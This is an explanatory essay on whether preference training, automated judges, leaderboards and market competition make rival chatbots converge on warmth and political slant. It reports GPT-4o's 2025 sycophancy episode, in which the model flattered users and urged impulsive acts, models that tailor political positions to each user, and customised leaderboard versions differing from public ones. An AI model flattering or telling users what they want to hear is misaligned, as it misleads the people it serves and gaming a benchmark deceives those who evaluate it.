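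Taking the majority's choice also makes a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose 60% of people prefer warm answers. If three randomly chosen raters judge each pair of answers, the majority picks the warm one 65% of the time. With 25 raters, it does so 85% of the time. A developer who pays for more raters and keeps only the majority's choice will therefore train the chatbot to favour warmth more strongly, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

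Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the spread of raters' judgements as well as the average. Given one pair on which raters disagreed and one on which they didn't, it identified the disputed pair about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. Developers could use such predictions to leave disputed pairs out of training, but the study didn't test whether their chatbots would then differ more from one another.

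### Do automated raters make the same mistakes?

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended prompts, with 25 people judging each answer or pair. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four language models prompted to judge. The automated scores matched people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or when answers were of similar quality.

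Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. Answers of nearly equal quality give a judge little variation to predict, and when people disagree, their average rating is less certain. A useful benchmark would be how well half of the human raters predict the other half's ratings of the same answers. Still, if a judge gives different scores to answers that people like equally, training can teach the chatbot to favour one of them for no good reason.

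This would make different developers' models more alike only if their automated raters tended to favour the same answers. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that they do. The researchers compared people's choices in the HH-RLHF dataset with a small reward model's scores, before and after the model was trained on that dataset. Even after training, in 26% of pairs the model gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected.

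They also had a version of GPT-4 judge the same answers. It agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. So two automated raters with separate training often disagreed with people on the same pairs. In some of these cases, the people may have made a mistake or faced an ambiguous choice.

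Automated raters also favour some styles and policies over others. When Revel and colleagues rewrote answers to sound more positive, the reward model's choices conflicted with people's more often. Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a risky request. In 68% of these cases, a language model acting as judge favoured the answer that complied, and in 18% it favoured the refusal. For ambiguous requests, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant.

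This judge would give a chatbot lower scores if its developer made it ask more questions. Developers who rely on similar judges would have the same reason to keep their chatbots from asking, even if many users liked being asked.

### Would a shared judge pull models together?

A shared bias can move two models without making them more alike. Suppose two developers use the same judge but tell it to aim for different levels of warmth, 0.2 and 0.8. If the judge's bias makes each model 0.1 warmer than its developer intended, the models end up at 0.3 and 0.9, still 0.6 apart.

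The result is different if the judge has a favourite position of its own. Suppose it prefers 0.6, and gives equal weight to the squared distance from the developer's target and the squared distance from 0.6. The highest-scoring positions are then halfway between each target and 0.6, so the models end up at 0.4 and 0.7, half as far apart as their targets.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models gave slightly higher scores to answers from the language model they were built on, or from related models, whichever ratings they were trained on. If each developer builds a reward model from its own language model, this bias could help keep rival developers' models different. If several developers use the same reward model, it could make all their models behave more like the one it was built on.

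The experiment by Murthy and colleagues offers a hint that sharing a reward model can make models more alike. In half of their training runs, all four combinations of model and dataset used the same reward model. The estimated balance between the goals of seeming informative (1) and seeming kind (0) settled at about 0.7 in all four. The other half trained directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and Qwen ended up close to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced.

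However, the models didn't converge in this way on the other quantities, and the two training methods also differ in other ways. The researchers didn't investigate whether the shared reward model was responsible. A direct test would be to train several models with one judge and then with separate judges, keeping everything else the same. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

### Training from written principles

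A developer can write down how the chatbot should behave and have a language model pick whichever answer fits the description better, so an automated rater doesn't have to imitate people's average preferences. Anthropic's version of this is called constitutional AI.

Written principles can lead to positions that no mixture of raters would produce. In the divided population from earlier, every weighted average of the raters' ideal points lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A developer who wants a very terse chatbot, at 0.1, can't get one by reweighting these raters. But a judge that always picks the answer closer to 0.1 would keep rewarding terser answers until the chatbot reached 0.1.

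Bhatia and colleagues tested part of this idea, using fixed labels instead of a judge. They had a language model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked the same side as preferred throughout. Training directly on the pairs raised a small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 percentage points when the supportive answers were preferred. The model moved only part of the way towards opposition when the labels were reversed, because it had rarely taken that side before training. Training with a separate reward model barely changed its stance in either direction, probably because that method limited changes to the model more strongly. A developer can therefore choose a position that doesn't come from raters, but the starting model and the training method affect whether the chatbot adopts it.

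A written rule can also protect a minority that a vote would ignore. Zhang and colleagues give the example of refusing a request if any user thinks the chatbot should refuse. If only 10% of users want a refusal, the complying answer wins a majority vote, but the rule still requires a refusal. They looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. In all 21 cases where the disagreement was about whether to comply, the judge preferred the complying answer. A chatbot trained on the stricter rule would therefore score lower on the benchmark, and its developer might be tempted to relax the rule.

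Principles stop rival models from becoming alike only if developers write different, specific ones. "Be friendly" could describe an answer that scores 0.5 for warmth or one that scores 0.9, so the judge has to choose the level. Two developers who gave the same judge that instruction could end up with equally warm chatbots without agreeing on how warm to make them.

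## Where have developers placed their models on warmth and political slant?

Beyond experiments on what ratings can do to a model, released products show which positions developers choose. During 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer at some points and less warm at others. Tests have mostly placed developers' models on the same side of the political centre, but at different distances from it.

### ChatGPT's swings in warmth

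On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

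Sycophancy differs from warmth, since a warm answer can still tell someone that their plan is bad. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* calls the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous", and supportiveness is part of warmth, so the episode is at least indirect evidence about warmth.

#### What the thumbs contributed

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

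A new signal can do this without anyone changing the old one. Suppose the main signal is highest at 0.4 on a scale from blunt to flattering, the thumbs ratings are highest at 0.9, and each score falls by the square of the distance from its peak. If the thumbs ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the highest-scoring position is $0.4 + 0.5w$. A 20% share moves the model to 0.5, and a 50% share moves it to 0.65. These numbers are made up, and OpenAI didn't give its real weights. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings.

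Users can penalise flattery with a thumbs-down, but only if they dislike it when they read it. Someone who gets praise for a bad plan might press thumbs up and regret the plan a month later. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A larger penalty for each thumbs-down wouldn't have solved this, because the users who were misled had no complaint yet.

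OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. Ratings and usage from a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version because the users seemed to like it. It later said this was the wrong decision. Ratings had helped to change the model on a trait that people disagree about, and OpenAI then reversed the change despite the test users' approval, partly because of public feedback after the release.

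#### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Krishna and colleagues report that users complained the new model was colder and more mechanical. Besides comparing nine developers' models, they ranked 144 traits by how readily GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5, expressed them. The table shows some of the changes, with rank 1 for the most readily expressed trait.

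| Trait | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 79th | 17th | Up 62 |
| Structured | 9th | 1st | Up 8 |
| Mystical | 111th | 136th | Down 25 |
| Enthusiastic | – | – | Down 47 |
| Nostalgic | – | – | Down 52 |
| Poetic | 29th | 124th | Down 95 |

Enthusiasm is probably the closest of these to warmth, and its fall fits the complaints. But patience, which can also convey warmth, rose. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5, so we can't tell from it how cold that model was or whether OpenAI had already adjusted the tone by GPT-5.1.

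Krishna and colleagues think it highly likely that the two models share a base model. If so, later training alone moved "poetic" by 95 places, and a developer can still change a model's manner considerably after pretraining.

GPT-5.1's rankings correlated more closely with those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.906) than with those of the earlier OpenAI model (0.831). We'd expect this if the two developers were converging, but the study included no earlier Claude model, so it doesn't show whether they were further apart before. Overall correlations can also hide differences on contested traits.

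#### One default or several?

OpenAI said in its first account of the GPT-4o problem that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and it promised a choice of default personalities. The warmth setting it added in December 2025 let users choose among several levels, with a single default.

Complaints about too much flattery in April and too little warmth in August could come from two camps of users or equally from a population that mostly agrees. If everyone's ideal warmth were near 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a model at 0.9 would seem gushing and a model at 0.3 would seem cold. The British trial in which moderate warmth was the most engaging fits the second explanation. To tell whether there are two camps, OpenAI would need to know whether the people who disliked the April version were the ones who missed GPT-4o in August.

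### Tuning models to Arena's voters

Leaderboards give developers another reason to change a model's manner. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

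Testing many versions raises a developer's best score even if all of them are equally good. If each measured score is typically off by 10 points in either direction, the best of 27 independent scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A model with 20 extra points looks as though it would beat an equally good rival 53% of the time.

If the versions differ in manner, private testing also shows a developer what voters like. A developer could enter models at 27 levels of warmth and see which one won most often. Developers who did this would find similar answers, because they'd be surveying the same voters. Singh and colleagues counted the versions but didn't measure how their manner differed, so it isn't clear whether Meta used them this way.

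Developers can also train on the votes and prompts they collect. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is strong evidence that a developer can tune a model to a particular rating scheme, but it doesn't show which qualities changed. A model could win more often by being more accurate, writing longer answers or sounding friendlier.

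Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. If Arena's voters do make models more alike, they probably have the most influence on the developers with the most data. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, as they disclose. They also entered private versions of models themselves to measure the advantage of doing so.

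A leaderboard may not rank the model that people use. Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 on Arena, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the public one. A developer can therefore make its model behave one way for Arena's voters and another way for customers, so the products could differ even if all the Arena versions were equally chatty.

Arena corrects for stylistic habits such as adding lists, which supports the view that voters respond to presentation. But politeness doesn't seem to help models in general Arena votes, so voters may do little to push models towards or away from warmth.

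### How slanted do models seem to American users?

Political slant can also be shown on a scale from 0 (wholly left-leaning answers) to 1 (wholly right-leaning answers), with balanced answers at 0.5. Most of the studies use "left" and "right" in the American sense because their questions come from American politics.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the largest study of how users perceive political slant in AI models. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans which way the answers leaned. They chose questions on which people can agree about the facts and still disagree about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. According to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025), 10,007 people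 made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers in pairs.

On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Averaged over everyone, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

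The agreement between parties matters because whether an answer seems slanted depends partly on who reads it. If only Republicans had called the answers left-leaning, their judgment might have reflected their own politics more than any slant in the models.

#### Do people want neutral answers?

The researchers then told the models to be neutral. The new answers presented more than one side and used words like "complex" and "balance". People found them less biased and better, and said they would be more likely to use a model that answered this way. Republicans noticed the reduction in slant most.

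In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports on a later round with models available by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality, although each party's supporters rated answers slanted their own way more highly than their opponents did.

Some of that preference could come from how people use words. A Democrat who likes a mildly left-leaning answer might call it unslanted. The experiment with instructions is more convincing, because the researchers changed the answers themselves and people's opinion of their quality rose. But Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cites Stanford researchers who say that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. People might want balance when they judge an answer in a survey, but agreement when they're talking to a chatbot about something they care about.

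If Hall's result holds in everyday use, people's ideal points for slant cluster near 0.5 even though their own politics are divided. The median rater would then want a balanced answer, and a developer whose model leaned either way could win more approval by moving it to the centre.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another OpenAI model grades the answers for signs of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's anger. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and an older reasoning model, o3, scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.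 Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did in all the models.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That figure includes all the answers about cooking and spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide to how ChatGPT answers questions about abortion. The main score is also of limited use for tracking models' positions, because it measures how biased an answer is but not in which direction. Two models that lean opposite ways could get the same score.

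Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing political requests equally well. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Apart from Llama 4's, the scores look close.

Yet Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models in Hall's late-summer round. Both results can be right, because a model might write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, but argue for abolition when someone asks whether the country should keep it. That model would get a perfect score for even-handedness and still lean left by default.

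Results also depend on which model does the grading. Anthropic graded answers with Claude, then checked 250 prompts with GPT-5. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one hadn't engaged with the request. Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, and reports that models' verdicts on slant often differ from those of Americans. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models classifying news often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

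### Independent tests in 2026

Schaul (2026) repeated part of the Westwood study for the Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Schaul asked six models the study's questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The percentages in the last column come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

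| Company | American users' view, published May 2025 | Model in June 2026 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral | V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab | – | Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic | – | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google | Closest to neutral | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

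The two sets of results use different measures, so only the order of the companies is comparable. OpenAI and Google were at opposite ends both times. DeepSeek's model was near neutral in the earlier study and near OpenAI's in the later one, while xAI's moved the other way. The results show no sign that the developers were converging on one position. Small gaps in the last column mean little. If Schaul used all 30 questions, Grok and Claude differ by a single answer.

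The word limit makes it harder to present both sides, and Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way. But Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the other models could have too. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings. Schaul checked for chance variation by asking each question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable.

Models also tend to score left of centre on political quizzes. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites Sakhawat and colleagues' finding that 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular quiz. In another study Timoneda cites, models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums, so quizzes may exaggerate how far models are from the centre on actual policies.

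#### Answers that depend on the user

Timoneda's own experiment used 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers to test whether a model has a single political position. In each one, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question, then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models from different developers scored the replies, and Timoneda checked their scores against human judgements.

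On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took each user's side. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, but it didn't simply agree with them. Grok sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

Averaging can hide these differences. If a chatbot answers at 0.2 for liberals and 0.8 for conservatives, and talks to equal numbers of each, its average position is 0.5. A chatbot that gives everyone a balanced answer has the same average, even though only the first agrees with its users.

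Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped siding with liberals on abortion but still sided with conservatives, while its average position had not changed.

The systems were more alike on settled topics. Five of the six kept the same position with every user on climate change and Nazism, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. All six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so a system that declines to take sides on abortion is following a policy, not incapable of agreeing.

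### Models marketed as politically distinct

If developers divided the market by politics, Grok and Arya would be the obvious models for right-wing users. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on conservative principles.

The evidence on Grok's political slant is mixed. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. On the Political Compass, Grok had moved right since earlier tests, but the Pew Research quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings also cites a New York Times analysis in which Grok's answers moved right on more than half of the questions between May and July 2025. Yet shortly afterwards, Americans rated it the most left-leaning major model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations place Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it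 the only right-leaning model of eight.

Some of Grok's political shifts came from its owner, Elon Musk, rather than from raters. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. In the Washington Post's test, Grok's answers on transgender rights were all right-leaning, which matches Musk's public views, but its answers overall leaned left more often than right. The Decoder suggests that someone had deliberately changed Grok's answers on certain topics. That would also explain why different sets of questions place it at different points on the political spectrum.

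Arya's results conflict more sharply. On Brookings' quizzes it gave conservative answers to almost every question, and it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. In the Washington Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Arya picked from a list of opinions on the quizzes, while the Post asked it for a short explanation, so Gab may have changed which opinions Arya endorses without changing how it usually argues. The model could also have changed between the tests. Even within Brookings' study, Arya gave a different answer to 42.5% of the questions when they were repeated.

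Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited mostly conservative sources but scored on the left on both quizzes. So a product with a distinctive political brand doesn't necessarily have a distinctive political position.

### A common median, the largest group or separate clusters?

These records could fit several patterns from the spatial models. Developers might all choose the raters' median, all choose the position the largest group likes best, or form separate clusters that serve different people.

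The median rater's favourite answer can be far from the largest group's. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40% of raters want answers at 0.2 on the political line, 25% want them at 0.5 and 35% want them at 0.8. An answer at 0.5, the median, beats any other in a pairwise vote. But if raters press thumbs up only for answers within 0.1 of their ideal point, and nobody presses thumbs down, an answer at 0.2 gets the most approval. Two developers with the same raters could therefore take different positions just because one collects comparisons and the other collects thumbs-up ratings.

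If Hall's ratings are a good guide, the median American user probably prefers balanced answers. Gemini is near that position and the other major models are to the left of it, at least in short answers to direct questions. This doesn't fit well with the idea that developers are competing for the general public's approval, particularly since an instruction to be neutral improved people's ratings. Hall told the Washington Post he was surprised that the other developers hadn't caught up with Google.

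The models might be closer to the political median of the raters developers hire than to that of the public. If those raters lean left of the public, models trained on their choices would too. Outsiders can't check this because developers publish little about their raters' politics. Brookings recommends recruiting raters with more varied political backgrounds.

The models don't always follow the largest group either. According to Gallup polls that Schaul cites, most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, yet OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against it. But someone can favour the death penalty and still give the best rating to an answer that covers both sides.

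Some evidence suggests that models form separate clusters, but these don't divide cleanly into left and right. Developers differ more clearly in whether their models present both sides, refuse, or agree with the user. So far, political pressure hasn't made the models more alike. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models, but in 2025 Brookings found no meaningful shift to the right among mainstream chatbots other than Grok.

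Warmth is harder to compare because the detailed record covers only OpenAI. Its shifts in warmth look like a search for a level that most users would accept, with some models too warm and others too cold. If OpenAI had wanted to keep a loyal group of users who liked effusive answers, it would have had little reason to replace GPT-4o with a colder model for everyone. But one company's search for the middle doesn't show that developers are converging. Nobody seems to have tracked the warmth of several developers' default answers from release to release, which would show whether OpenAI's rivals moved with it.

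## What keeps models apart?

Rival developers have a reason to keep their models different if people want different things and each person uses the model that suits them. Pooled votes can't show whether people want different things, so researchers need repeated choices by the same people, and Arena's records contain some.

### Do people rank models differently?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. They ranked the dataset's 20 models separately for each user, then compared each personal ranking with the ranking from everybody's votes. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average rank correlation was only 0.04, which means that on average there was almost no correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one. With Elo scores, which change a little after each vote, the average was 0.43.

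The paper concludes that a single leaderboard misleads most users, but each personal ranking is based on few votes. These users asked 59 questions on average, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's votes. Suppose everyone had the same tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points on Arena's scale. A score estimated from six votes would typically be off by about 140 points. A personal ranking would then correlate with the true one at only about 0.6, or about 0.4 for someone with 25 votes. The Elo result is therefore close to what we might see if all users had the same tastes.

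Both methods used the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain why the Bradley-Terry figure is so much lower. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry scores capture personal preferences that Elo scores smooth away. Bradley-Terry scores may also be unreliable with so few votes. The best-fitting score is infinitely high for a model that wins every vote it appears in, and infinitely low for one that loses every vote. This will happen often when a model appears in only two or three of a user's votes, and the order of such models may then depend more on the software than on the user.

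The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.10 for the Bradley-Terry average. That shows how precisely they know the average across users, but not how reliable each user's ranking is. The paper doesn't report a more informative test, which would split each person's votes in half and check whether the two resulting rankings agree with each other more than with other people's.

Even reliable differences in how people rank models might not come from taste. A programmer and a novelist who want the same manner from a model could still rank models differently because the models are good at different tasks. Rankings can also depend on how people phrase their requests. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote benchmark prompts to suit imaginary users, such as a beginner, and found that this could change which model won. Language models did the judging, so the result doesn't show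 that real beginners would pick the same winner.

### Which traits do people disagree about?

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, uses 241,768 Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate how much people value traits of an answer, such as length, readability and tone, and how much their preferences vary. People differed mainly over style. Their preferences also depended on the task. They liked complex language in answers about maths or coding but usually disliked it in practical advice.

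This fits the distinction between agreed and contested qualities. But the 2024 data contain only about two votes per user, and the 2025 data barely more than one, because Arena's records didn't link a user's sessions. Caoui therefore has to infer how tastes vary from the overall pattern of votes, using assumptions about how people choose. Arena also attracts researchers and engineers, who may notice differences that other people would miss.

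Style matters enough to affect how developers compete. The draft estimates that the value people got from chatbots rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. More capable models accounted for 71% of the gain in coding, while tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain in practical guidance.

Developers also changed their models' styles in different ways. OpenAI's newer models used simpler words, while Anthropic's used more complex ones. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta sounded more positive, while the tone of Anthropic's hardly changed. The developers may have been aiming at different users, as Caoui suggests for word choice, but we can't tell their intentions from the votes.

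### When the same answer is worth less the second time

Developers would have another reason to make their models differ if an answer lost value when several people used it. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies this with a model of producers, such as writers and marketers, who use AI tools to make content. The producers compete directly with each other, while developers compete only through the producers' choice of tool.

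Each kind of content $k$ has a value $d_k$. If $C_k$ producers make the same kind, each of them earns

$$\frac{d_k}{C_k^{\gamma}}$$

where γ (gamma) sets how much producers lose by coinciding. At γ = 1, they split the value equally.

Suppose there are two producers and two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2. A producer working alone would always make the kind worth 3. If both do that, each earns 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching. Neither knows what the other will make, so each chooses how often to make each kind. The table shows the results when both choose the same odds.

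| | Chance of making the kind worth 3 | Average earnings each |
|---|---|---|
| Both ignore competition | 100% | 1.5 |
| Equilibrium | 80% | 1.8 |
| Best for both | 60% | 1.9 |

Competition makes the producers' work more varied, but not as varied as would be best for them together. A producer who makes the more valuable kind of work takes part of its value from the other producer, and counts this as a gain even though it adds nothing to their total.

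Raghavan proves that variety in equilibrium rises with the number of producers and with γ, and never exceeds the best amount. Total value in equilibrium is always at least half the highest possible. When there are very many producers and γ = 1, they make each kind in proportion to its value, here 60% and 40%. Osborne and Pitchik's competitors also spread out to match demand as their number grows.

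#### How a rating differs from this payoff

A rating given to one answer in isolation doesn't fall when other models give the same answer. If raters score one kind of answer 3 and another 2, every developer who trains on those scores will favour the first, however many rivals do the same.

Asking raters to compare two answers doesn't necessarily keep models different. Serving a minority may benefit a model only if dissatisfied raters can withhold their support, for example by voting that "both are bad". Users can also leave, so competition for them can reward variety that a forced choice between two answers would discourage.

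Raghavan suggests that Arena might produce a different ranking if people chose among several answers. Similar chatbots would split their supporters, so a distinctive one could rise even if it was less capable. For the same reason, competitors gain from standing out when each judge has one positive vote. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* tries to give minorities more influence by changing the ranking method instead.

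#### Testing it with a word game

Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a game in which players think of something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Six small open models played 25 letter-and-category combinations, and a seventh checked the answers. In the main tests, players who gave the same valid answer shared the point. Each player could adjust how random their model's choices were.

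As the number of players grew, they chose more randomness, but still less than would have been best for the group. The best model also depended on how many players there were. When each played alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%. But Phi-3.5 earned more when there were many players, because it could give a wider range of valid answers. When Llama's choices were more random, much of the added variety came from wrong answers. A benchmark based on a single answer from each model would therefore have ranked Llama higher, even though Phi-3.5 was more useful with many players.

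Changing the prompt was a poor substitute for changing the model. The researcher tried 11 prompts, including some that asked for unusual answers, at three levels of randomness. A clustering program then sorted the results perfectly by model. In a second experiment, four image generators competed to match app icons, and those that were worse on average still had a role.

How much this affects developers depends on what people use chatbots for. A job applicant has a reason to avoid the tool that everyone else uses, and Raghavan cites recruiters who complain that AI-written CVs look the same. But someone who wants a recipe loses nothing if a stranger gets the same one.

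### Can competition serve people with different needs?

Developers may also have aims that conflict with users' interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when one user can still do well by choosing among such developers. Their condition, *market alignment*, is that some weighted sum of the developers' goals, with no negative weights, roughly matches the user's goal.

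Suppose two drug companies each offer a chatbot to a doctor. Both want patients to recover, but each also wants to sell its own drug, and a sale for one is an equal loss to the other. When we add their goals together, the sales cancel out and only the patients' health remains.

Suppose that both chatbots give slanted advice that scores 0.6 for patients' health, when honest advice would score 0.8. The doctor would switch to any provider that offered honest advice. Because both companies value health, the switch would raise the sum of their payoffs by 0.4. At least one company must gain 0.2 or more, so it has a reason to be honest, and the slanted advice can't be an equilibrium.

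The argument holds only if the companies have different biases. If both earned more when doctors spent longer chatting, adding their goals together wouldn't cancel that bias. Competition may therefore protect users less as developers' aims become more alike.

#### Separate behaviour for each user

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. Its game has two versions, one in which each provider can treat each user differently and one in which each provider has to use a single policy for everyone.

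They define two conditions:

- *Weak market alignment* means that each provider's goal splits into a separate part for each user, and that some weighted sum of the providers' parts for a user roughly matches that user's goal.
- *Strong market alignment* means that each provider's own goal is roughly a weighted sum of the users' goals.

Again, no weight can be negative.

With personalisation, the weak condition is enough to ensure that, in every equilibrium, each user does about as well as they would with a provider that shared their goals and knew only what all the providers know. If a user were doing worse, some provider could gain by making that user a better offer, without changing what anyone else saw.

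With a single policy, the same condition can leave everyone badly off. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a fact that two providers know. Provider 1 gains 1 if Ann learns it and 3 if Ben doesn't, while Provider 2 gains 1 if Ben learns it and 3 if Ann doesn't.

| | Ann | Ben | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, nobody reveals the fact | Uninformed | Uninformed | 3 | 3 |
| Single policy, either provider reveals it | Informed | Informed | 1 | 1 |
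| Personalised, each informs the user it wants to inform | Informed | Informed | 1 | 1 |

Under a single policy, a provider that told Ann would also have to tell Ben. It would lose by telling them both, so neither provider tells anyone. With personalisation, Provider 1 tells only Ann and Provider 2 tells only Ben. Both providers do worse than if they had stayed silent, but neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

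A single policy can work under the strong condition if it is best for every user. Revealing all the facts might be such a policy, but no single level of warmth is best for people who want different amounts. A provider can sometimes get around this by using the first turn to ask what the user wants. Every user then gets the same policy, although the model's answers differ. Collina and colleagues prove that this also protects users under the strong condition, as long as the extra turn is only a small inconvenience to them.

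Both papers prove their guarantees for providers that choose their policies strategically, but neither measures whether deployed models compete this way. The papers do test whether the conditions are plausible. The second uses surveys from 2017 and 2021 to compare language models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. Combinations of models matched each group better than any single model did, and adding models improved the match. Among ideological groups, the very conservative were the hardest to match. But these models were only answering survey questions, not competing for users. The theorems also concern decisions that users make with a chatbot's help, so they don't directly cover someone who simply enjoys a warm tone.

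### Reward models for individuals

To personalise a chatbot through training, a developer needs to know what each person would reward. Barreto and colleagues, who described the usual training method, also proposed a reward model with two parts. One part measures features of an answer and is the same for everyone. The other gives each person their own weights for those features:

$$r_i(y) = w_{i1}\,\phi_1(y) + w_{i2}\,\phi_2(y) + \dots$$

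Here $r_i(y)$ is person $i$'s reward for answer $y$, each $\phi$ is a shared feature and each $w$ is a personal weight. The developer learns the features from many people's ratings and can then estimate a new person's weights from only a few of their ratings.

This form can represent ideal points. Suppose a person's reward falls with the square of the distance between an answer's warmth $x$ and their ideal $t$. Then

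$$-(x-t)^2 = 2t\,x - x^2 - t^2$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer a person prefers. The shared features are $x$ and $x^2$, and only the weight on $x$ differs between people. It is 0.4 for someone whose ideal is 0.2 and 1.6 for someone whose ideal is 0.8.

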